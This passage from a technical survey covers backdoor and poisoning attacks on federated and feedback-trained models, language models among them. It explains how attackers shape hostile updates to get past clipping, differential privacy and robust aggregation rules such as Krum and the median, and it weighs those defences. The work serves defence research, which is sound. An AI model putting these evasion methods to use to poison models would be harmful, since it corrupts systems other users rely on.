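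The attack still worked when 50 of the 1,000 users were hostile, though only for some phrases. For five of the ten phrases, the backdoored model lay outside the bound of 15 used in part of the experiment. Tighter bounds and heavier noise defeated the attack but also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

This result probably differs from the one on digits more because of the choice of target than because of the attackers' share of the update. Fifty hostile users in a thousand can contribute 5% of M, and Sun and colleagues' one in thirty could contribute 3.3%, a difference too small to explain much. Hardly anyone on Reddit writes about pasta from Astoria, so few honest updates correct the backdoor, whereas honest users in the digit experiment had the right answers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also measured the backdoor immediately after one round, before honest users could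 weaken it.

This erosion hinders an attacker who takes part only occasionally. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed to overcome it. Before sending an update, the attacker uses his own data to simulate how other users' updates will change the model over the next few rounds. He then adjusts his update so that the backdoor still works at the end of the simulation, which makes other users less likely to overwrite it.

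They tested this against clipping on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The server picked ten users per round for 2,000 rounds, and the attacker took part in 100 random rounds among the first 500. Although only 100 of the 20,000 contributions were hostile, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20% when the attacker didn't plan ahead. Planning ahead helped less on language tasks. The backdoor's average accuracy after the last hostile update was 31% with planning and 11% without it in next-word prediction, and 30% and 27% in judging the sentiment of tweets.

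The attacker was stronger than the figure of 100 in 20,000 suggests. Whenever he took part, he was one of ten users and could move the model by M/10, three times the share of M that Sun and colleagues' attacker had. The experiment shows that clipping gives less protection than the digit experiment suggested, but half a percent of contributions might not be enough on a real phone keyboard. The attack needed more rounds when the server picked more than 20 users at a time, and Sun and colleagues say that realistic phone systems pick 100 to 1,000. Wen and colleagues conclude that servers still need clipping to prevent model replacement, but should add other defences.

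### How developers choose M

The length of an update depends on the number of weights, the learning rate and how long each user trains, so a bound of 3 may be strict for one model and too loose to matter for another. Developers have to compare M with the lengths of honest updates to their own model. The bound that worked for Sun and colleagues was somewhat above the length of most honest updates, but they gave no general method for choosing one.

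According to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), the developers of SwiftKey, a phone keyboard, tried a range of bounds, compared how well the model learned under each, and chose 0.01. They wanted a low bound because training with formal privacy guarantees, which the next section covers, requires noise in proportion to M. But when the bound was too low, clipping distorted the gradient and made the model noticeably worse.

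A server can also adjust M automatically during training. *DP-LAC* (2026) proposes a way to do this for language models. One simple rule would be to set M so that 90% of the updates in each round are shorter. Attackers can raise M under this rule by sending very long updates. If 5% of users do this, M rises to a length that about 95% of honest updates fall below, which is tolerable. If more than 10% do, they can make M as large as they like. A server that adjusts M therefore also needs to set a fixed maximum for it.

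A smaller M gives more protection, but it affects honest users unequally. The model makes most of its mistakes on people whose data is unusual, and mistakes produce long updates. Suppose a tenth of a keyboard's users write in a dialect that the model predicts badly. Their updates have length 12 and point in roughly the same direction, because they all need the same corrections. Without clipping, they move the average by 1.2 in that direction in each round. Setting M = 3 leaves updates shorter than 3 unchanged but reduces the dialect users' effect on the average to 0.3. The model then learns the dialect about four times more slowly, and may never fully learn it if other users' updates point the other way.

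The server can't tell from length alone whether a long update came from a dialect speaker or an attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that federated learning is supposed to let people with unusual data influence the model. When they tested clipping, they decided against setting M at the median length because shortening half of all updates greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

### Why a short update can still do harm

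Even a well-chosen M limits only the distance that the weights move. Let f(x) be the score that the model gives to some output on input x, and let s be the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. A small change Δ in the weights changes the score by about

s · Δ

which is at most ‖s‖ · ‖Δ‖. Clipping limits one user's ‖Δ‖ to ηM/n, but nothing limits ‖s‖, which differs from input to input. An attacker can look for inputs where it is large.

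The attacker can also choose the direction of his update. In a model with a million weights, a random change has only about a thousandth of its length (one over the square root of a million) in any given direction. A change of length 0.1 aimed at the chosen score therefore moves it as much as a typical random change of length 100. Most honest updates, though not random, are unrelated to the attacker's chosen input, so they can be much longer than his and barely affect its score. A limit that is small compared with honest updates may therefore still allow a backdoor. The attacker on the spam filter in the first section needed to move a single weight by 0.2, which he could do in two rounds under a limit of 0.1 per round.

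The Reddit experiments show how much the necessary length depends on the target. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how long an update had to be to plant various phrases, after the attacker had scaled it up by 80:

| Phrase that triggers the backdoor | Planted word | Length of update |
|---|---|---|
| pasta from Astoria is | palatable | 89.5 |
| pasta from Astoria is | delicious | 53.3 |
| pasta from Astoria is | amazing | 37.3 |
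| pasta from Astoria tastes | delicious | 26.7 |

A bound of 30 would cut the "palatable" update to a third of its length and leave the last update unchanged. Common words were easier to plant than rare ones, but rare phrases were easier to use as triggers. Rare triggers help an attacker because few honest users will correct them.

### Attack and defence in 2025 and 2026

DOPA may be the strongest published attack on clipping. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested it with one hostile user among 100. The server picked ten users per round and the attack lasted 50 rounds, so the hostile user could expect to take part about five times.

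DOPA puts most of its effort into the trigger, a small pattern that the attacker adds to an image to activate the backdoor. The attacker makes several copies of the current model and trains each one a little differently, to imitate the variety among users. He then searches for a pattern that makes all the copies give the wrong answer he wants, and trains his own update on images with that pattern. The researchers compared it on CIFAR-10 with Neurotoxin, an older attack that hides the backdoor in weights that honest training rarely changes, and with A3FL, which also tunes its trigger. The percentages show how often the trigger worked:

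| Attack | Hostile users out of 100 | No defence | M = 1.0 | M = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 23.7% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 79.4% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.6% |

Clipping easily stops Neurotoxin here, even with ten hostile users. Against the attacks with tuned triggers, a bound of 1.0 doesn't help, and a bound of 0.1 helps only against A3FL.

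The DOPA figures may overstate how much one user can change a model. A pattern that fools several near-copies of the current model may well fool the current model too, before the attacker has sent any update. Some of DOPA's success could therefore come from the pattern alone, which limits on updates can't prevent. The success rates in the comparison don't separate this effect from what the model learned. The attacker also has to add the pattern to every image they want the model to misread. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that such triggers are unlikely to turn up in practice unless the attacker can manipulate the model's inputs. The rating attacks don't need that access to plant an answer to an innocent user's question.

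Published results on attacks can also be wrong because of coding errors. Dao and colleagues found that the official code for the A3FL attack allowed pixel values that no real image could have. When they fixed this, the attack became significantly less effective. They also found that studies differed in how many users were hostile, how often those users took part, and whether they shared data, so success rates often can't be compared across papers.

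Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, ran more carefully matched experiments, with simple fixed triggers and four hostile users out of 100. Against clipping with noise, the backdoor worked 0.4% of the time on handwritten digits, 66% on small pictures of clothing and 71% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, which a developer could have accepted, but it didn't protect the model. These results suggest that the original success on digits was a favourable case. A developer who wants to rely on clipping would have to test it on their own task.

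Some recent attacks make hostile updates resemble honest users' updates in direction as well as length. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) argues that any defence based on a single signal can fail once attackers optimise against it, and proposes scoring each update on several signals.

Lian and colleagues found that, without any defence, going from one hostile user to four or more raised the backdoor's success rate in every comparison, by averages of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the task and setup. The extra users helped mainly because they sent more hostile updates. When a single attacker sent four boosted updates in different rounds, the success rate came within 6.1 points of what four attackers achieved with one each.

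## Mathematical guarantees on how far a few users can move a model

Clipping limits how far one user can move a model's weights, but a small change in the right direction can still plant a backdoor. If the server also adds enough random noise to each update, the developer can prove a limit on how much one user can change the model's behaviour, though the noise usually makes the model less accurate. The combination of clipping and noise comes from differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop published results from revealing people's data.

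### How clipping and noise give a guarantee

Training with noise is random, so the same data can produce different models. Let P(S | D) be the probability that training on data D produces a model in the set S. The set can be anything, such as all the spam filters that block messages about a certain company. Training has user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P(S | D′) ≤ e^ε · P(S | D) + δ

for every set S and every two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them also contains all of one user's data.

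One user can multiply a probability by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 20 when ε is 3. The definition also allows a small additional change, δ. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually set δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of users. At δ = 1/n, even a system that picks one user at random and lets that person choose the whole model satisfies the definition with ε = 0.

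Clipping makes the guarantee possible. Adding or removing one user moves the sum of clipped updates by at most M. Suppose the server then adds random noise to every weight in the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 4M. With and without the user, the noisy sum follows two bell curves whose centres are at most M apart. If the sum lands x·M from the "without" centre, measured towards the other one, the ratio of the two curves' heights is

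e^((1 − 2x)/32)

This exceeds e only if x is below −15.5, which is almost four standard deviations out and has a probability of about 5 in 100,000. One round therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00005. Without clipping, the centres could be any distance apart, so no fixed amount of noise would be enough.

The guarantee also covers anything people later compute from the model without going back to the data, including its answers to users. But the ε of each round adds up. A week on Cursor's five-hour cycle is about 33 rounds, so with ε = 1 per round, the total could reach 33. More careful accounting gives lower totals, but they keep growing as long as the same people contribute. A developer who wants a lasting guarantee has to limit how often each person takes part, as Google does for its Gboard keyboard.

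The total over all rounds also accounts for users who react to a model that one account has changed. If the account affects those users only through the released models, their reactions add nothing to the total, because the guarantee already covers those models.

### From privacy to poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that the definition of differential privacy also limits attackers. If training without a hostile user would rarely produce a model with some harmful behaviour, adding that user can't make it produce one often, whatever they send. This holds even if the attacker knows everyone else's data and how the server generates its noise, as long as they don't know the noise it actually draws. The proof is for single training examples, but it works the same way for users if the privacy guarantee is user-level.

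To extend the limit to k colluding users, add them to the data one at a time. If δ is 0, each addition multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so after k additions

P(S | D with k hostile users) ≤ e^(kε) · P(S | D)

The table shows this upper limit for a bad outcome that has a probability of 0.001 without an attack. A dash means that the formula gives a value above 1, which doesn't limit a probability.

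| Hostile users | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.020 | – |
| 2 | 0.0074 | 0.403 | – |
| 5 | 0.148 | – | – |
| 7 | – | – | – |

If δ isn't 0, each step also adds δ, and each later step multiplies that amount by e^ε, for a total of δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). With ε = 1, five hostile users and δ = 0.00001, the total is less than 0.001. An honest user turning hostile counts as two steps, because one removes the honest data and the other adds the hostile data, so the factor for one such user at ε = 1 is 7.4.

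The same limit applies to the average rate of a bad behaviour. In *LLM Hypnosis*, 200 hostile ratings made a model prefer a falsehood 51% of the time, up from 5%. Under user-level privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, one account could not have raised the average rate above 13.6%, no matter how many ratings it gave. Two accounts could have raised it to 37% at most, and with three the guarantee no longer rules out any rate.

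### What the probability ranges over

The probability in these formulas comes from randomness in training, which includes the noise and, in some analyses, the selection of users for each round. Everyone's data stays fixed, including the attacker's. A probability of 0.001 means that if the developer repeated the whole training on the same data with fresh randomness, about one run in a thousand would produce a bad model, not that one answer in a thousand would be bad. If the developer's actual run is a bad one, all users get the bad model.

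The developer also has to know how likely the outcome is without an attack, which the theorem doesn't provide. Confirming a probability of 0.001 by experiment would take thousands of training runs on data known to be clean. The limit is of little use when the starting probability is high, as it is for behaviours like the insecure code in *LLM Hypnosis*, which the model could already write.

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on differentially private learners. The attacks succeeded when the attacker could alter enough examples, but they did less damage than the theorem allows. Either the real protection is stronger than the theorem guarantees, or better attacks exist. Work on such proofs continues in papers such as *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning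 Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026).

### Weak noise and strong noise

The noise that Sun and colleagues added to clipped updates in their digit experiment was too weak to give a strong guarantee. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) repeated the experiment with 24 users per round in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. With M = 5, one user could shift the average update by 5/24, or about 0.21. The weak noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.16, which is smaller than that shift. By the calculation above, a single round with ε = 1 would need a standard deviation of about 0.83.

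Naseri and colleagues compared both kinds of noise. One hostile user took part in each of 300 rounds and tried to make the model classify any image with a white corner pixel as a 0.

| Defence | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping, M = 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping, M = 5, with weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Clipping, M = 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| User-level privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
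| User-level privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

The paper's conclusion that differential privacy defends better than clipping or weak noise holds for the comparison with M = 5, but clipping at 3 defended almost as well as differential privacy with ε = 3 and kept about 12 points more accuracy. With ε = 8, the model was both less accurate and more vulnerable than with weak noise. The measured 6% doesn't follow from the theorem, because the calculation of ε assumes that the server picks users at random, and this attacker took part every time.

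Strong noise helped more on language tasks, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy. In an attack on how a keyboard-style model completed three phrases about London, the backdoor still worked 60% to 70% of the time with clipping. Differential privacy with ε = 1.2 reduced this to between 39% and 50%, while accuracy on ordinary words fell from about 20% to 16%. On judging the sentiment of tweets, ε = 2.2 reduced the backdoor's success from 95% to 15%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, not far above guessing between positive and negative.

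Strong noise can also help against more attackers than the theorem covers. With ten hostile users out of 100 on the digit task, ε = 3 reduced the backdoor's success from 67% to 20%. The theorem's bound for ten attackers is a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion, which is too loose to explain this result. A cleverer attack might have succeeded more often.

As with clipping, the server has to add the noise itself. In another version of differential privacy, each device adds noise to its own update before sending it. When Naseri and colleagues let the attackers skip this step, the backdoor worked better than with no defence, presumably because the noise weakened only the honest updates.

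*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) found that adding more noise for stronger privacy gave tighter limits on an attack's success, but didn't necessarily let the developer prove that more of the model's predictions would survive. At ε = 1, one hostile user might divide the right answer's probability by e and multiply a wrong answer's by e, so the right answer is guaranteed to survive only if it starts out more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the wrong one. A smaller ε lowers this requirement, but the extra noise also makes the model less accurate, so the right answer may no longer be likely enough to meet it.

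### The cost for language models

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives recent figures for two small language models. One of the tasks was MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither:

| Model | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.2% | 79.6% | 78.9% |

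Gemma lost about 8 points and LLaMA more than 30. Relaxing ε from 3 to 8 recovered at most about 2 points on this task but raises the factor for one hostile user from 20 to almost 3,000, which looks like a bad trade for protection against poisoning.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* notes that most evaluations of language models protect single text records, so protecting whole users may reduce model performance more than these figures suggest. A per-record guarantee is weaker for people who contribute more. If ε is 0.1 per rating, an account with 200 ratings has a total ε of 20, which puts practically no limit on its influence.

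Other projects offer guarantees for units other than the user. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma, a language model pretrained with differential privacy, protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a hostile author gains influence by writing more. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) is closer to training on ratings, but its guarantee covers each prompt, not each user. Nobody appears to have published a user-level guarantee for a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings.

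The noise in the sum depends on M and doesn't grow with the number of users, so it affects the average less when a batch includes more people. This gives a popular service an advantage over a laboratory experiment with few users.

A developer who advertises differential privacy without giving ε, δ and the unit of privacy has promised very little protection against poisoning. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in which one hostile participant among ten makes a model leak the others' secrets, and reports that differential privacy "as currently deployed" didn't stop it.

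### Tuning a model by majority vote

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) presents BBoxER, a different approach to post-training, the adjustments that a developer makes to a language model after its main training. BBoxER makes a random change to a small part of the model and compares the result with the best version so far. In the simplest case, s users each vote for one of the two versions, and the majority's choice survives. After b rounds, the users have affected the model only through b yes-or-no results. An attacker can influence which version wins but can't propose their own changes to the weights.

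Suppose the attacker can change m votes in each round. This can reverse the result only if the honest vote is within m votes of a tie, which leaves at most 2m + 1 possible counts. Labiad and colleagues put the probability of each count at no more than 1/√(2πs). Adding up the counts and the rounds, they conclude that the attacker's chance of changing the final model is at most

(2m + 1)b / √(2πs)

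The proof uses too small a probability for each count. Two users voting at random tie half the time, but the formula caps that probability at 28%. Using 2/√(2πs) instead repairs the proof and doubles the final limit.

Even the original formula needs a very large number of votes to give a useful limit. In the main experiments, s was 7,473 and b was 150. With those values, the formula gives 2.1 for a single changed vote per round, which limits nothing. To get the attacker's chance below 5%, the developer would need about 13 million votes in every round, or 52 million with the correction. Having more users helps if the attacker's number of votes stays the same, but if the attacker keeps a constant share of the votes, the limit gets worse as the service grows.

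Here the probability is over the honest votes, which the theorem assumes are independent. Independence is harder to ensure than properly random noise, because a developer can check its own random number generator but can't stop users from reading the same complaint about a new version and voting accordingly.

The method improves models somewhat. After 150 rounds on school mathematics problems, Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rose from 77.3% to 77.8%. The "votes" were results on individual problems, so the tests don't show how well the method would learn from people's preferences.

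### Recommenders that tolerate fake users

Voting can also take place among models. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains many small recommendation systems, each on the ratings of a random group of users. Each system nominates an item for a given user, and PORE recommends the ten items with the most nominations. A fake user can affect only the systems whose groups include them, so the developer can calculate how many nominations a given number of fake users could change.

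PORE then guarantees that, with at most e fake users, at least r of the ten recommendations stay the same, even if the fake users know the whole system and rate every item. PORE estimates the nomination rates from a sample of possible groups, so there is a small chance, 0.1% in the experiments, that r is wrong for at least one user.

In the smallest experiment, PORE trained 100,000 systems, each on a group of 200 of the 943 film raters. With these settings, the theorem can't guarantee even one recommendation against more than 10 fake users, about 1% of the total. With 10 fake users, about 90% of the groups contain at least one. Using smaller groups would extend the guarantee to more fake users but make the recommendations less accurate.

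The guarantee barely changes accuracy when there is no attack. With groups of 300, 33.3% of the recommended films were ones users had rated in held-out data, compared with 33.1% for a single system trained on everybody. The main drawback is having to train so many systems. The developer also needs a set of ratings without fake users to calculate r.

PORE's proof covers the preservation of good recommendations in general, but it doesn't limit how many people see a particular product that an attacker wants to promote. Even if nine of ten recommendations are safe, that product can still take the tenth place. The proof also assumes a given number of fake users, so how useful it is depends on how hard it is for an attacker to get more accounts than that.

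Training thousands of copies of a large language model would be far too expensive, but guarantees can also be proved using other ways of combining models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses aggregation to certify single tokens, phrases and sentences of generated text against poisoned training data, and reports that little earlier work had addressed this problem.

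## Robust aggregation in place of the average

A few hostile voters can't overturn a majority vote unless the honest result is close. Robust aggregation applies this idea to users' updates. The server still collects one update from each user but combines them with a rule, such as the median, whose result a hostile minority can't move arbitrarily far. The method adds no noise, so a developer might hope for protection without the loss of accuracy that strong noise causes.

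Suppose five users propose changes to one weight: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The mean and the median are both 0.3. If the last user turns hostile and sends 1,000, the mean jumps to 200.2 while the median stays at 0.3. If he sends −1,000, the mean falls to −199.8 and the median only to 0.2. Whatever he sends, the median stays between 0.2 and 0.3. If the user who sent 0.4 joins him, the two can move the median anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest and highest remaining honest values. Three hostile users out of five can set it to any value.

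Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no weighted average has this property, because one hostile user can always set the average to any value he wants, as in the model replacement attack described earlier. Clipping also prevents this, but a clipped average still counts every update, whereas most robust rules largely ignore updates that lie far from the rest.

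### Four rules

The coordinate-wise median repeats the example above for every weight in the model. If fewer than half of the updates are hostile, each weight's change stays within the range of the honest values. With n updates to d weights, sorting takes about dn log n steps, slightly more than the dn steps of an average.

The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. The server discards the largest and smallest values, a share β at each end, and averages the rest. In the example with 1,000, dropping one value at each end leaves 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.3. This uses more of the honest users' data than the median does, but β has to be at least as large as the share of hostile users, which the developer can only guess.

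Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate such rules can be. Suppose m users have n examples each and a share α of the users is hostile. For models with a simple bowl-shaped loss, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The trimmed mean comes close to this limit. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more users join. The first term comes from hostile users and doesn't shrink if their share stays the same. If each user has 100 examples and 1% of users are hostile, the two terms are equal at 10,000 users. At a million users, the first is ten times the second.

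Aggregating each weight separately is a problem in large models, because equal errors in d weights produce an error vector √d times as long as the error in any one weight. For a model with a million weights, that factor is 1,000. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the median and trimmed mean with estimators that avoid this factor under the same assumptions about honest gradients.

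The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, whereas the mean minimises the total squared distance. Each update pulls the result towards itself with the same strength however far away it is, so hostile updates can't drag the result arbitrarily far unless they make up at least half. No formula gives the median directly, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which starts from a guess, weights each update by one over its distance from the guess, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. The experiments in *FedSECA* (2024) used three passes.

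Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one user's update and discards the rest. (Krum was a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) Picking the update closest to all the others wouldn't work, because one hostile user could send something enormous to shift the centre while an accomplice sent an update at the shifted centre. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates:

1. Choose f, the largest number of hostile users to allow for. It must satisfy 2f + 2 < n.
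2. For each update, measure the squared distance to every other update.
3. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances.
4. Apply the update with the lowest total.

With 20 users, Krum can allow for eight hostile ones, but the proof that it works also requires honest updates to agree closely. If four of the 20 users are hostile, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the distance between a typical honest update and the true gradient to be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. An update based on a few clicks from one person will rarely be that accurate.

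Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared these rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 users whose data differed. Their comparison included Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum would pick, and Bulyan, which uses Krum to select a set of updates and then takes a trimmed mean. The last column gives accuracy without an attack:

| Rule | Hostile share tolerated | Server's work | Accuracy |
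|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | dn | 86.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | below 1/2 | dn log n | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | up to β, below 1/2 | dn log n | 86.6% |
| Geometric median | below 1/2 | dn per pass | 84.6% |
| Krum | just under 1/2 | dn² | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | just under 1/2 | dn² | 86.2% |
| Bulyan | about 1/4 | dn² | 81.1% |

Krum's accuracy is terrible because it learns from one user per round and throws away everyone else's work.

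### Hostile updates that look honest

A rule that "tolerates" hostile updates limits how far they can move the result, but they can still do harm within that limit. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a simple example. Three honest users send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile users send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which came from an honest user but has the opposite sign to the honest average, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

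*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far an attacker can push in this way. Suppose an attacker controls 24 of 50 accounts, and the honest values for some weight follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A majority is 26, so he needs two honest values above his own. He has all his accounts send μ + zσ, using the largest z that leaves about two honest values above it, and the median then lands on his value.

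The paper puts z at 1.75, but this treats the two honest values as a share of all 50 users. As a share of the 26 honest users, they give a z of about 1.4. An attacker who controls fewer accounts must stay closer to the mean. With 10 hostile users out of 50, he needs 16 of the 40 honest values to lie beyond his, and z falls to about 0.25. He doesn't need to see anyone else's data, because he can estimate μ and σ from the updates his own devices would honestly have sent.

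Even a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation can do harm, because the attacker can push every weight in the direction he wants, round after round, while honest users' errors tend to cancel out. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every weight from every user by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on handwritten digits and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10.

The same attack works against Krum. If the honest values for each of d weights vary independently, two honest updates typically lie a squared distance of 2dσ² apart. A hostile update that shifts every weight by zσ lies (1 + z²)dσ² from a typical honest one. When z is below 1, the hostile update is typically closer to the honest ones than they are to each other. Several identical hostile updates are also at distance zero from one another, which further lowers their total distances.

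With 20% of users hostile and z = 1, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. These must be relative reductions, since the model's accuracy was below 60% to begin with. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the hostile updates, whereas the robust rules gave them more than 20% of the weight.

Baruch and colleagues could also plant backdoors. With 24% of users hostile and shifts of at most 0.2σ, a pattern in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image triggered the planted label 81% of the time under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum, but only 7% under averaging. With larger shifts on the digit task, the backdoor worked every time even under averaging. They reject averaging as a defence because one enormous update can ruin the average. Clipping would remove that objection, but they didn't test it.

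An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can tailor the attack to it. Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, describe attacks of this kind by Fang and colleagues. Against Krum, the attacker starts from the current model, moves in the opposite direction to the honest users' updates, and searches for the largest step that Krum will still select. Against the median and trimmed mean, the attacker works out whether each weight would normally rise or fall, then sends values near the honest users' lowest value if it would rise, or near their highest if it would fall.

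All these attacks depend on how much honest users differ. If a user has n examples, the variance of an honest update is roughly

σ² = a/n + b

where a measures the noise in single examples and b measures real differences between users. Collecting more data from each user shrinks a/n but leaves b unchanged. If people want different things from a model, the attacker can hide within their disagreement however much data the developer collects. Triple σ, and the attacker can push three times as far at the same z.

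### A search engine trained on clicks

Most of these experiments used labelled images. Wang and Zuccon's study is closer to live user feedback, because their model learned to rank search results from clicks. In each of 10,000 training rounds, ten participants each ran five queries, saw ten results per query, trained a local copy of the ranking model on the clicks, and sent that copy to the server.

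The researchers simulated clicks on four public datasets in which human judges had graded the documents for relevance. They simulated three kinds of honest user. On the datasets with five grades, "perfect" users always click a top-graded document and never a worthless one. "Navigational" users click 95% of the top-graded documents they look at and 5% of the worthless ones, and often stop after one click. "Informational" users are less selective and click 40% of the worthless documents. Hostile participants reverse the perfect user's behaviour, clicking every worthless document and no top-graded ones.

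A rough calculation gives the share of hostile users needed to erase the signal. For informational users, the gap between click rates on top-graded and worthless documents is 90% − 40%, or 50 points. For hostile users, it is −100 points. If a share q of participants is hostile, the average gap is 50(1 − q) − 100q, which reaches zero when q is one third. The threshold is 47% for navigational users and 50% for perfect users. This calculation ignores the order of the results and when people stop clicking, but it fits the experiments fairly well.

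When the server used an ordinary average, 20% hostile participants were enough to damage the ranking significantly with navigational or informational users. With perfect users, it took a larger share. Krum generally helped when at least 20% of participants were hostile, except on the smallest dataset, but mostly failed to help at 10%. The median and trimmed mean gave no protection with informational users when 30% or 40% of participants were hostile. At those levels, the hostile clicks had roughly cancelled the honest signal, leaving little for a better aggregation rule to recover.

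The attack from *A Little Is Enough* was usually less effective here than clicking on the wrong things. Fang's tailored attacks were more effective than such clicks, especially against Krum and Multi-Krum. With 30% or 40% hostile participants, Fang's attacks worked about as well when the attacker saw only the updates of the participants he controlled as when he saw everyone's.

Krum and the median also made the search results worse when nobody was attacking. Wang and Zuccon suggest that an operator with a reliable way to detect attacks could switch these defences on only when needed. That would preserve accuracy, but an operator is likely to miss an attack whose updates fall within the spread of honest ones. A developer could also repair the model after an attack. Wang (2024), in *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank*, proposes a way to remove one participant's contributions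 using stored past updates.

These results don't transfer directly to a public search engine. With ten participants, one attacker makes up 10% of the total. That setting is more like a group of hospitals than a service with millions of users.

### How many hostile users to expect

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers greatly exaggerate the danger. Researchers who study attacks often assume that 20% or more of users are hostile. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for attackers who can only corrupt the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who can break into it and send arbitrary updates. They estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25, so enough phones for 0.01% of a billion installations would cost $2.5 million, not including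 engineers' pay.

At these levels, they found that even plain averaging still learned:

| Task | No attack | 0.1% corrupt their data | 0.01% send arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They call this "highly robust", but they also write that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a commercial service. By that standard, the losses of nine or ten points in the last column are serious. They make a stronger case for defences that need little computation. With existing robust rules, even 1% hostile users reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings, and clipping protected the model as well as rules that need far more computation.

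The argument has two important limits for online learners. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so their results don't rule out a backdoor planted by a tiny share of users. They also assume that the company has already dealt with fake accounts. That may be reasonable for a keyboard whose maker can check that an update comes from a genuine phone. But a free account on a website costs much less than $25, and its owner can click thumbs up without breaking into anything.

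Some attacks also do little harm in their published form but may become effective with different settings. In *FedReview*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a popular attack that limits each hostile update's distance from any honest update to the largest distance between two honest updates. It did little harm when users trained for five passes over their data before reporting, even under plain averaging. When the researchers scaled the hostile updates up more aggressively, accuracy fell substantially, even with robust rules.

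*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to Shejwalkar and colleagues and assumes a worst-case attacker, who has full knowledge of the defence and sees every honest update before sending his own. He controlled up to eight of 20 participants and wanted to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. Against Krum, he needed only one hostile participant. He drew a line from the honest average to the update he wanted, then used repeated halving to find the furthest point along it that Krum would still choose.

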